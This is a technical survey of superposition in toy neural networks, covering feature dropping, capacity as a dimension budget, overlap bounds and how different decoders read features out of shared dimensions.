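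Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, a LessWrong post, varied the frequency of every feature at once. The main experiments used five features in two dimensions, with eight random starts for each set-up. When the most important features were also the most frequent, they tended to get dedicated dimensions, and there was less sharing than in the other set-ups. When the most important features were the rarest, every represented feature shared dimensions. Random frequencies gave results in between. These results roughly match what one would expect from the product of importance and frequency. A few features dominate the loss when the most important features are also the most frequent, while the two factors offset each other when the most important features are the rarest.

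With equal importance, however, Jain found that the models dropped a few of the most frequent features. In the pentagon experiment, the model dropped the rarest feature instead. Jain had no explanation for this. One reader suggested that frequent features need so much space that dropping one makes room for several rarer features. Another, Jake Ward, suggested that if a feature is active in nearly every input, the model can predict it mostly from the bias.

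A small example shows that both effects can matter. A model has one dimension for three equally important features, one always active and the other two each active 30% of the time. The bias can supply the average of the constant feature, which leaves a variance of only 1/12, the same as for a feature that is active a third of the time. If the model gives the dimension to the constant feature and drops the other two, the loss is 0.155. If it drops the constant feature and pairs the other two, the loss is 0.083 for the constant feature plus 0.030 for the pair, or 0.113, so dropping the most frequent feature is better.

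If all three features are twenty times rarer, with frequencies of 5%, 1.5% and 1.5%, dropping the most frequent feature and pairing the others gives a loss of 0.016. Pairing the most frequent feature with one of the others and dropping the third gives a loss of 0.005. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the overall density. If Jain's most frequent features were active in most inputs, the result doesn't conflict with the pentagon, where every feature was rare. Training could also explain Jain's result, since models with two dimensions often end in poor solutions.

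### Dropping features that are all alike

A model can drop features even when they are all equally important and equally frequent. *Emergent phases of superposition*, an MIT study, gave every feature the same importance and, in its main experiments, the same frequency, then examined how wide a layer must be to represent them all.

The experiments used the ReLU autoencoder, mostly with n = 10,000 features. Active features had values distributed uniformly between 0 and 2. The average number of active features per input, E, set the sparsity. Each model trained for 30,000 steps on fresh data. Every feature direction started with a length of 1, so training had removed any feature that was missing at the end.

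In narrow layers, identical features split into two groups. The vectors for one group had lengths near zero and those for the other had lengths of order 1, with little variation within each group. The study calls this partial representation. As the width increased, the represented group grew until it included every feature, which is full representation. Even in partial representation, the layer represented more features than it had dimensions, so superposition occurred even while some features were dropped.

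The split arises because each additional feature interferes with all the others. In m dimensions, two random directions of length 1 have an average squared dot product of 1/m. If the layer represents r features, about rp are active at once, and the variance of the interference on each feature is proportional to rp/m. A negative bias removes most of the false readings on inactive features, but it can't remove the errors on active ones. When n is large, features are very sparse and r is much larger than m, the total loss is approximately

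(n − r)(4/3)p + (2/3)(r²p²/m) ln(1/p).

The dropped features contribute the part on the left, which falls by the same amount for each feature added. Interference contributes the part on the right, which grows with r². The total is lowest at

r = m/(p ln(1/p)),

or at r = n if this formula gives more than n. Since E = np, the layer represents every feature once its width reaches about E ln(n/E). The constant in front depends on the distribution of feature values and happens to be 1 here.

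With 10,000 features and an average of 50 active, the formula gives a critical width of about 265. All the trained models with at least 350 dimensions were in full representation. The formula holds only in an extreme limit, so it is best used as a rule for how the critical width changes. A more exact numerical version of the theory matched the trained models well but slightly overestimated the loss in wide layers.

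Widening a layer slightly helps little when it is far below the critical width, because most of the loss comes from dropped features. Far above the critical width, most of the loss comes from interference, which falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows.

In this transition, the fraction of represented features rises smoothly to 1, whereas the small diagrams show jumps. The two results are compatible because, although individual features in partial representation are still either clearly present or nearly absent, switching one feature out of 10,000 between these states barely changes the fraction.

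In another set of experiments, *Emergent phases of superposition* gave features unequal frequencies, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε made the frequencies more unequal. The model tended to represent frequent features first and gave them more space. Because the rarest features came last, representing every feature required a wider layer, even though the loss at a given width was lower. Jain's larger models, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, also appeared to represent fewer features when frequencies were unequal.

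The two groups began to merge when ε was above about 1, and at ε = 2 the lengths varied continuously from frequent features to rare ones, with no clear line between represented and dropped features. Word frequencies in natural language follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so a sharp division might not appear with features as unequal as words. Most of these experiments also used independent features.

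### Training examples as features

All these experiments used unlimited synthetic data. With a small training set, a model can reduce its loss by memorising examples, which then take up space that features could use. Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied this with the same ReLU autoencoder in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). They used 10,000 equally important features, p = 0.001 and usually two dimensions, and trained each model repeatedly on a fixed set of T examples. They also scaled every example to length 1, which makes memorisation easier.

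With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activation vectors of the T examples formed a regular polygon. Each example received 2/T of a dimension, just as each feature in a pentagon receives 2/5. With many examples, the model arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate numbers of examples, the arrangement was hard to interpret, and the loss on new data rose before it fell again.

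Training examples are well suited to sharing dimensions because the model processes only one at a time, however many there are. In this data, each example also has only about 10 active features out of 10,000, so two examples rarely have any active features in common. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited numerical precision, the model could store any number of perfectly orthogonal examples of equal length in two dimensions.

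Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main pattern and looked for what determines when models switch to general features. One hypothesis was that the penalty on large weights eventually prevents the model from storing more examples. Changing the penalty didn't move the switch, which counts against this hypothesis. The other was that each feature must appear several times, in different combinations, before a model can separate it from the features that accompany it. Jermyn varied p, the probability that a feature appears in an example, and found that the switch came when each feature had appeared about 10 times in the training set, or at a training set size of T ≈ 10/p. For p = 0.001, that means about 10,000 examples. The rule was less precise in models with more dimensions, and the exact switch point differed between the original experiments and the replication for reasons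 nobody identified.

Jermyn also repeated individual examples within large training sets. In a set of 30,000, one example that appeared five times occupied a corner of the pentagon in place of a general feature. When more than five different examples were repeated often enough, the model stored five of them and none of the general features it would otherwise have learned.

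## Capacity as a budget of dimensions

Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives. It is 0 if the model drops the feature, 1 if the feature has its own dimension, and between 0 and 1 if the feature shares. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats a layer's dimensions as a budget to divide among features, and works out the best division exactly for one simple model.

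### A feature's share of a dimension

The capacity of feature i compares its direction's overlap with itself to its overlap with every direction in the layer:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes j = i, so the numerator is one of its terms and Cᵢ can't exceed 1. A dropped feature has wᵢ = 0 and, by convention, a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity feature dimensionality. Their formula looks different, but Shi and colleagues show that the two formulas are equal.

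When all directions have length 1, the numerator is 1, and the common arrangements are easy to work out:

- A feature orthogonal to all others has C = 1/1 = 1.
- A feature in an antipodal pair has C = 1/(1 + (−1)²) = 1/2.
- A feature in a triangle has C = 1/(1 + (−0.5)² + (−0.5)²) = 2/3.

Features can share a dimension unequally. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, with lengths 1 and 0.5, their capacities are 0.8 and 0.2.

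In these examples, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, which is 1 for a pair and 2 for a triangle. Less even arrangements leave some capacity unused. If a third direction in a plane lies midway between two perpendicular ones, the capacities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to only 1.83.

The total cannot exceed m. To see why, suppose the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The reading wᵢ · h then has a covariance of ‖wᵢ‖² with xᵢ and a variance of Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², so its squared correlation with xᵢ is Cᵢ.

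A different linear reading of h may do better. The covariance matrix of h is F = WWᵀ. If W has rank m, F has an inverse, and the best linear reading of xᵢ has a squared correlation of

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.

Since no linear reading can beat the best one, Cᵢ is at most ℓᵢ. Adding up the ℓᵢ gives

Σᵢ ℓᵢ = tr(F⁻¹ Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ) = tr(F⁻¹F) = m,

so the capacities add up to at most m. If W has a lower rank, the limit is that rank. Both Cᵢ and ℓᵢ depend only on the directions, so the bound also holds when the features are correlated. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove the bound using the same ℓᵢ, which statisticians call leverage scores.

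### Dividing the budget

Suppose that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss. The best allocation then uses the whole budget, and what remains is to split m dimensions among n features. The useful quantity is a feature's marginal benefit, −∂L/∂Cᵢ, which is the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. (For each set of capacities, L is the lowest loss that any weights with those capacities can achieve.)

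Take two features with capacities between 0 and 1 and marginal benefits of 5 and 3. Moving 0.01 of a dimension to the feature with the higher benefit reduces its loss by about 0.05 and adds about 0.03 to the other's. The original allocation therefore wasn't the best one. At the best allocation, no such move can help, so all features with capacities between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit. Call this common threshold μ. The rule for all features is then:

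- Cᵢ = 0 if the marginal benefit is at most μ even at zero capacity
- 0 < Cᵢ < 1 if the marginal benefit equals μ
- Cᵢ = 1 if the marginal benefit is still at least μ at full capacity

Scherlis and colleagues use this rule to explain why many features in trained autoencoders have a capacity of almost exactly 0 or 1. A very important feature would still gain from more capacity, but it can't have more than one dimension.

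The rule also assumes that directions exist for every allocation within the limits. Scherlis and colleagues proved that, under their formula, one can construct suitable directions for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to m. Any other definition of capacity that satisfied the same two assumptions would lead to the same rule.

Equal marginal benefits don't guarantee the lowest loss, however. Suppose two equally important features each have half of one dimension, so their marginal benefits are equal by symmetry. Under diminishing returns, each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. Moving 0.1 of a dimension from one feature to the other then helps the second less than it hurts the first, so the equal split is best. Under increasing returns, each increase helps more than the one before, so the same move reduces the total loss. Moving more capacity in the same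 direction keeps reducing the loss until one feature has the whole dimension.

If each feature contributes separately to the loss, this argument applies to any two features with fractional capacity. Under increasing returns, the best allocation therefore has at most one such feature. Because the budget is a whole number of dimensions, there can't be exactly one, so every feature either gets its own dimension or is dropped. So superposition requires diminishing returns, at least in this setting.

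### The quadratic model

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues chose a network whose loss they could write in terms of capacity. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squares,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output ỹ is the total plus a bias b. With n neurons, the network could square every feature separately and make no error. With fewer neurons, it has to combine features. Unlike the ReLU autoencoder, it computes a single number and never reconstructs its inputs.

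Written in terms of the feature directions, the output is

ỹ = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ + b.

The target contains no products of different features, so the middle sum is pure interference. Assume that the features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis κ, which here is just the average of xᵢ⁴. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

E[L] = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

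The factor κ − 1 is the variance of xᵢ². The product xᵢxⱼ has a variance of 1 at any kurtosis. A higher kurtosis therefore increases the loss from a given error in a feature's own coefficient, but not the loss from a given amount of interference.

Let sᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖². By the definition of capacity, feature i's squared overlaps with the other features add up to sᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1), so

E[L] = Σᵢ [(κ − 1)(sᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2sᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)].

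Each feature now has its own term, and the other features affect it only through its capacity. Setting the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives the best squared length,

sᵢ = (κ − 1)vᵢ / (κ − 3 + 2/Cᵢ),

and substituting this back gives the loss from feature i:

Lᵢ = (κ − 1)vᵢ² [1 − (κ − 1)/(κ − 3 + 2/Cᵢ)].

The marginal benefit is minus the derivative of Lᵢ with respect to Cᵢ:

−∂Lᵢ/∂Cᵢ = 2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

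Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by κ − 3. If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so returns diminish and sharing dimensions can be worthwhile. If κ is below 3, returns increase, and the best network gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and drops the rest. If κ is exactly 3, the marginal benefit is constant at 2vᵢ². If all features are also equally important, every allocation that uses the full budget has the same loss.

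When κ is above 3, all sharing features have the same marginal benefit, so the expression in square brackets has the same value for each of them. Calling this value λ and solving for capacity gives

Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3),

with results below 0 replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m. A feature gets a dedicated dimension if vᵢ is at least λ, and the network drops it if vᵢ is at most 2λ/(κ − 1). Features can therefore share only if their importances differ by a factor of less than (κ − 1)/2.

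### Why sparsity raises kurtosis

Kurtosis is high when much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. Let a feature be zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. When it is active, its square averages 1/3 and its fourth power averages 1/5, so

κ = (p/5) / (p/3)² = 9/(5p).

(Rescaling the feature to variance 1 doesn't change its kurtosis.) The numerator is proportional to p and the denominator to p², which is the same difference in scaling that favours sharing in the two-feature example.

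For this distribution, κ exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. If active values are instead +1 or −1 equally often, κ is 1/p and the threshold is 1/3. If they follow a normal distribution, κ is 3/p, so any sparsity is enough. Shi and colleagues warn against applying the kurtosis threshold to other models, because it depends on the quadratic loss and on independent features centred on zero. The ReLU autoencoder meets neither condition, since its feature values lie between 0 and 1. Its threshold of 4/7 for an equal pair is close to 0.6, but it comes from a different calculation.

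### Six features in three dimensions

Take six features, three dimensions and p = 0.1, so that κ = 18. With an importance of 1, the loss from each feature is

Lᵢ = 17 − 289/(15 + 2/Cᵢ).

A feature's loss is 17 if it is dropped, 1.79 at a capacity of 0.5 and 0 if it has a dedicated dimension. Returns diminish steeply, since the first half of a dimension reduces the loss by 15.2 and the second half by only 1.8. If all six features are equally important, the best allocation gives each a capacity of 0.5, for a total loss of about 10.7. Giving three features a dedicated dimension each and dropping the other three would result in a loss of 51.

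But when features are dense, equal sharing has a higher loss than keeping some features and dropping the rest. At p = 0.9, κ is 2, so equal sharing has a total loss of 4, while keeping three features and dropping three has a loss of 3.

Now return to p = 0.1 and let the importance V of one feature vary while the others stay at 1. As long as all six share, its capacity is

C₁ = 57V/(15(5 + V)) − 2/15.

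| Importance V | Capacity of the varied feature | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 2.125 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.40 |

The network drops the feature when V is at most about 0.18 and gives it a dedicated dimension when V is at least 2.125. Between these values, the feature's capacity rises smoothly with V.

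Sparsity affects the two limits very differently:

| p | κ | Dropped when V is at most | Dedicated dimension when V is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

As features become sparser, the lower limit falls towards zero, so the network keeps even features of very little importance. The upper limit never exceeds (n − 1)/(m − 1) = 2.5, so in this model a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others never shares a dimension, however sparse the features are.

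Scherlis and colleagues trained networks of this size and found that the capacities broadly matched the predictions. The overall pattern stayed the same when they replaced the squaring with a ReLU or a GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and changed the target function to match. With dense features, the varied feature jumped from being dropped to having its own dimension, while with sparse features it shared dimensions in between.

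### Small groups and one large group

The ReLU autoencoder shows the same broad pattern, but capacity within the sharing region depends less on importance. When Scherlis and colleagues trained it on six features in three dimensions and varied the importance of one, that feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range, whereas in the quadratic model it would have risen steadily. The feature still shared dimensions when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

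The loss from an antipodal pair suggests why. Six features fit into three dimensions as three pairs. If one of them takes a whole dimension, the other five have two dimensions left, which hold only two pairs, so the model must either drop a feature or have positive interference. Dropping one adds about p/3 to the loss, while keeping the important feature in a pair adds (1 + V)p²/6. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss until V reaches about 2/p, which is 200 at p = 0.01. With five dimensions, the other five features have four dimensions left and need only one pair. Scherlis and colleagues didn't find very important features sharing in that case.

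This difference reflects two ways of using a full budget. Scherlis and colleagues proved that a layer's capacities add up to m exactly when its represented features form groups with two properties. Features in different groups are orthogonal, and the directions within each group are evenly balanced over the dimensions that the group occupies. "Balanced" means that

Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ = λI

within the group's own space, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. Mathematicians call such a set of directions a tight frame. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain, one can rebuild any vector in that space by multiplying each direction by its dot product with the vector, adding up the results and dividing by λ.

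Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the structure with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair along the remaining axis, so the two groups don't interfere with each other. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has a capacity of 1/2, for a total of 3.

Within a group, a feature's capacity is its squared length divided by λ, and the capacities add up to the number of dimensions the group occupies. This total must be a whole number, which limits how capacity can be allocated across small groups. But each group has its own λ, so its directions can all be scaled together without changing any capacity. A single large group can divide its dimensions among its features in any proportion, but that division fixes the relative lengths of all its directions.

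Fixed lengths are not a problem in the quadratic model. A less important feature has a smaller coefficient in the target, so it needs a shorter direction as well as less capacity. The best solution has the same λ for every sharing feature, so they can all form one large group, and often they must. In the example with V = 1.5, one feature has a capacity of 0.74 and the other five have 0.45 each. No smaller set of these capacities adds up to a whole number, so all six features must belong to the same group.

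In the ReLU autoencoder, every represented feature needs a direction of length about 1, regardless of its importance. Small groups of features make this easier and also allow arrangements such as antipodal pairs, whose interference the ReLU can remove.

Group size affects how easily researchers can understand individual neurons. If a layer consists of antipodal pairs, they can rotate its axes so that each neuron carries just two features, but with one large group, neurons mix many features under any rotation. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that choosing the architecture might give some control over how polysemantic a network's neurons are.

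### What capacity does not measure

Capacity describes the arrangement of feature directions, not how accurately a decoder can recover the features. A feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2 at every level of sparsity. This matches a linear decoder's score, but a ReLU decoder scores much higher when features are sparse.

Even with the same inputs, layers with identical capacities can perform differently. Six features can occupy three dimensions as three antipodal pairs, or point along the six diagonals joining opposite corners of an icosahedron. Any two of these diagonals have a dot product of about 0.45 or −0.45, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 1/2, the same as in a pair. The quadratic model has the same loss with either arrangement, but the ReLU autoencoder doesn't, because some of the diagonals have positive dot products. Without a bias, a single active feature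 produces false readings of 0.45 in the icosahedral arrangement and none in the pairs.

A feature's capacity also does not by itself determine its loss on the task. In the quadratic model, a feature with a capacity of 0.5 has about 11% of the loss of a dropped feature when p is 0.1, but 43% when p is 0.5.

Capacity also doesn't show whether the network uses a feature. A layer could give a feature its own dimension, and therefore a capacity of 1, even if no later layer reads it. Shi and colleagues therefore treat causal use as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, such as how the output changes when the feature is altered inside the network.

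Total capacity doesn't show whether a layer uses superposition, because a layer with m dedicated features and one with 2m features in antipodal pairs both use their full budget. Telling them apart requires looking at each feature's capacity.

### Layers that use their whole budget

In the quadratic model, the best solution always uses the full budget. Nobody has proved this for the ReLU autoencoder, so Ivanov and colleagues tested it by training 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity. Total capacity was close to m throughout, with a slight shortfall when features were very sparse.

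They then proved that if the total capacity is exactly m, every represented feature's direction must be an eigenvector of WWᵀ, meaning that multiplying it by this matrix changes only its length. Directions with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, and those with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame. To prove this, they compared each Cᵢ with the leverage score ℓᵢ. If the totals are equal, each Cᵢ must equal its ℓᵢ, which happens only when wᵢ is an eigenvector. Scherlis and colleagues had already established essentially the same group structure with a longer proof.

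Their results also cover layers that fall slightly short of the full budget. The shortfall is the sum of the gaps ℓᵢ − Cᵢ, so a small shortfall allows few large gaps. If a layer uses 98% of its budget, for example, the features whose capacities are at least 20% below their leverage scores can account for at most 0.02/0.20, or 10%, of the total leverage. Ivanov and colleagues use this to explain their sparsest models, in which a few features were spread over several eigenvalues while the total capacity stayed close to m.

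In a narrow layer, a total capacity close to the budget of m dimensions is weak evidence of a neat geometric arrangement, because random directions also come close to it. Random directions of length 1 have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so n of them have a total capacity of roughly nm/(n + m − 1). For 1,024 features, that is about 98.6% of the budget in 16 dimensions but only 67% in 512, so a total close to m is much more informative in wider models.

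Using the full capacity budget doesn't determine how the features are arranged. Eight features each have a capacity of 3/8 whether they sit at the corners of a cube or of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Trained models form the antiprism. To distinguish such shapes, Ivanov and colleagues examine the full pattern of dot products within each group of features.

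Researchers have confirmed that budgets are nearly full only in toy models, where the feature directions are known. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a measure for networks whose features are unknown. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Each learned feature gets a share based on how often and how strongly it is active, and the shares determine an effective number of features. This number is 1 if a single feature accounts for all the activity and D if D features have equal shares. The layer's compression ratio is this number divided by the number of neurons, so a layer with 100 neurons and an effective 250 features has a ratio of 2.5. The result depends on which features the sparse autoencoder finds.

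## How many features a layer of a given width can hold

The capacities of a layer's features add up to at most the layer's width, m, but any number of features can share that total. Width alone therefore doesn't determine the maximum number of features a layer can hold. That maximum also depends on how many features are active at once, which decoder reads them, and whether the decoder must succeed on every input or only most.

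### The minimum overlap between directions

When features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and one can calculate the minimum. Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m. Shi and colleagues derive a lower bound on the total squared overlap, which counts each pair twice:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

The proof uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n. W has only m rows, so at most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m equal n/m, so it is at least m(n/m)² = n²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal entries contribute n, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

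For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The squares of these four numbers add up to 1.5, and five directions give 7.5, so the pentagon has the least total overlap possible. Any tight frame reaches the minimum, including a set of antipodal pairs that fills the space. (The minimum rises if some features must have dimensions of their own.)

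This bound does not limit n. The smallest possible average squared overlap is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which never exceeds 1/m, so in a layer of 1,000 dimensions the typical overlap can stay near 0.03 whether the layer holds 10,000 features or 10 million. However, each feature's total squared overlap with all the others grows with n, averaging at least n/m − 1.

A layer can even keep every overlap small. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) repeats a standard proof that uses random directions. By its formula, about 5,700 dimensions are enough for a million directions whose overlaps are all below 0.1, and about 2,800 more are enough for a billion. The number of nearly orthogonal directions can therefore grow exponentially with the width.

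### From overlap to error

The overlap bound becomes a bound on reconstruction error only under further assumptions. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance σ², and the decoder reads each feature by taking the dot product with its direction. The total expected squared error is then σ² times the total squared overlap. For the pentagon, this is 7.5σ², which is worse than the 5σ² error from always guessing zero.

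A linear decoder that multiplies every reading by 2/5 reduces the pentagon's error to 3σ² without changing the directions. No linear decoder can do better, because encoding and decoding together form a matrix of rank at most m, which leaves an error of at least (n − m)σ².

The connection weakens further with a ReLU decoder, which can remove negative interference, and with correlated features, whose overlap can help even a linear decoder.

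Garg and colleagues show that features can be read without interference even when their directions overlap. A decoder reads each feature with a vector, which they call a probe. Even if the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, the decoder can read both perfectly as long as the probe for "cat" is orthogonal to the direction for "happy" and the probe for "happy" is orthogonal to the direction for "cat". Garg and colleagues also construct layers with more features than dimensions in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and linear probes still read every feature accurately. This requires long vectors. If directions and probes all have lengths close to 1, features can be read accurately only if their directions are nearly orthogonal.

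### Reading every input with one linear map

Garg and colleagues then ask how wide a layer must be for a single fixed linear decoder to recover every feature's value to within ε on every input with at most k active features. Feature values lie between −1 and 1.

A width proportional to k² log n is enough to hold n features when k are active at once and interference must stay below a fixed ε. If the overlap between every two feature directions is below ε/k, then k active features together cause an interference below ε. Random directions achieve a maximum overlap of μ when the width is (log n)/μ², up to a constant factor. Substituting ε/k for μ gives a width of (k² log n)/ε².

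Another arrangement might still work with a smaller width, so Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the width. Feature directions can overlap harmlessly, so the proof has to show that probes overlap with the directions of other features. Garg and colleagues put the dot products between all probes and directions in an n-by-n matrix. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries are close to 1 because each probe must respond to its own feature.

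A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if such a matrix has too low a rank, it must have a large off-diagonal entry, which means that two features interfere. One interfering pair isn't enough to prove the bound, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of about n/(4k) features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are many such pairs, so at least 2k others must each interfere with some feature by more than ε/k. At least k of those shift its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates k of them together produces an error above ε.

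The resulting lower bound on the width is proportional to k² log(n/k)/log k, which is nearly quadratic in k. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

For on/off features, adding a bias and a ReLU to the decoder doesn't lower this bound, because they change the values of readings without reversing their order. If a feature sometimes has a higher reading when inactive than when active, no bias followed by a ReLU can separate the two cases. In an antipodal pair, the ReLU still helps a lot on average over inputs. The pair fails when both features are active, but that is rare when features are sparse.

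### Sparse optimization and the triangle

A decoder that solves for all the active features together can work with much narrower layers. The best-known method is basis pursuit, from compressed sensing. It chooses the feature vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, among all those that could have produced the activations h. Given a suitable encoder, it can exactly recover every input with at most k active features from a layer whose width is proportional to k log(n/k). Doubling k roughly doubles this width, but roughly quadruples the width required for a linear decoder.

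The difference arises because a linear decoder reads each feature separately and treats all the other active features as noise, while basis pursuit looks for one set of features that explains the whole activation vector. This search normally takes many steps, so a single network layer can't carry it out. But Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can implement similar iterative decoders. A language model might therefore hold features that a linear probe can't read.

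A common condition on the encoder is that it roughly preserves the length of every vector with up to 2k nonzero entries. The limit is 2k because two inputs with k active features each can differ in up to 2k entries. If the encoder maps their difference to zero, both inputs get the same encoding. Suitable random directions meet the condition with high probability.

Spreading the directions as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee it. The triangle has the widest possible spacing for three directions in a plane, but w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. If all three features have the value t, the layer stores

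h = t(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 0,

which is also what it stores when no feature is active. No decoder can tell the two inputs apart, just as none could tell dark red from salmon pink in the colour example. The larger t is, the larger the error on at least one of them. If features can have negative values, even inputs with two active features can collide, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) also produce the same vector.

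### Reading most inputs

The quadratic width for linear decoding comes from inputs for which all the interference has the same sign, and such inputs may be rare. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√m, with either sign. When k features are active, their contributions to another feature's reading therefore partly cancel, and typically add up to about √(k/m) instead of k/√m. Keeping this sum small requires a width proportional to k.

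Vompa turns this into a guarantee for any one set of k active features, chosen before drawing the directions at random. Without noise, a linear decoder recovers every feature to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

With a million features, 10 of them active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 1,530 dimensions. The corresponding formula from Garg and colleagues, which covers every set of 10 features at once, gives about 25,800.

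In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once, Vompa found that a Gaussian approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. However, both the guarantee and the main simulations use random directions. A trained network learns its directions, and features in real data do not occur together at random. If a network gave overlapping directions to features that often occur together, typical inputs could be much harder to read than the formula suggests. They could also be easier to read, since some interference between correlated features is helpful.

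Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the ReLU autoencoder has a similar gap between typical and worst-case inputs. For on/off features, they count the model as successful when its output is positive for exactly the active features. If the feature directions are close to a tight frame and have small overlaps, the model succeeds on most random inputs with up to about m/log n active features, ignoring constant factors. Success on every input requires fewer than about √m active features, even in the best arrangements they study. The guarantee for random inputs has conservative constants. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it covers fewer than four active features on average at 99% reliability.

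Their theory also provides an exact test for any given set of directions. When feature i is off, up to k other features can raise its reading. When it is on, up to k − 1 others can lower it. A bias can separate the two cases on every input only if, for each feature,

(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring signs) < ‖wᵢ‖².

For an antipodal pair, the left side is 0 when k = 1 and 1 when k = 2, so the pair handles only one active feature. A triangle handles two, since the left side is 0.5 when k = 2 and reaches 1 only when k = 3. A pentagon handles only one. Checking this condition takes simple arithmetic, whereas verifying that a given encoder meets the conditions for basis pursuit is difficult.

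Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculate the threshold exactly for equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount apart from the sign. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. The model identifies the active features on every input with up to three of them, because 3/7 + 2/7 is less than 1, but not on every input with four. It still succeeds on some inputs with more, including one example where it identifies all six active features without a false positive.

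The table compares the widths that suffice, leaving out constant factors.

| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every input with up to k active features | k² log n |
| One linear map, random directions | most inputs with k active features | k log n |
| Basis pursuit, suitable encoder | every input with up to k active features | k log(n/k) |

Counting bits gives a much looser limit on the number of features than these formulas do. A dimension that can take 201 distinguishable values can carry about 7.6 bits. Specifying which 10 of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, so 24 dimensions are enough in principle. But a network could make little use of such a compact code, because its next layer can only take weighted sums and apply an activation function.

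### Computing with shared neurons

Networks have to compute new features as well as store existing ones. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer with m neurons has only m linear probes, so it can't extract more than m features one by one. To transform them all, its neurons have to work on several features at once.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network on a task of this kind. Its inputs were sparse features that could be positive or negative, and it had to output the absolute value of each. Since

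|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

a separate circuit for one feature needs two neurons. The model had 100 features, 40 neurons and importance 0.8ⁱ, so separate circuits would have covered only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the model shared neurons between them. In some of these models, most neurons were monosemantic and a few were highly polysemantic. A layer can therefore contain many neurons that are easy to interpret and still use superposition in the rest.

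Shi and colleagues describe how the sharing worked in one part of such a network. An active feature excited a neuron that also contributed to the output for an unrelated feature. Another neuron inhibited that output strongly enough to make the total negative, so the ReLU at the output set it to zero.

### The bound for families of tasks

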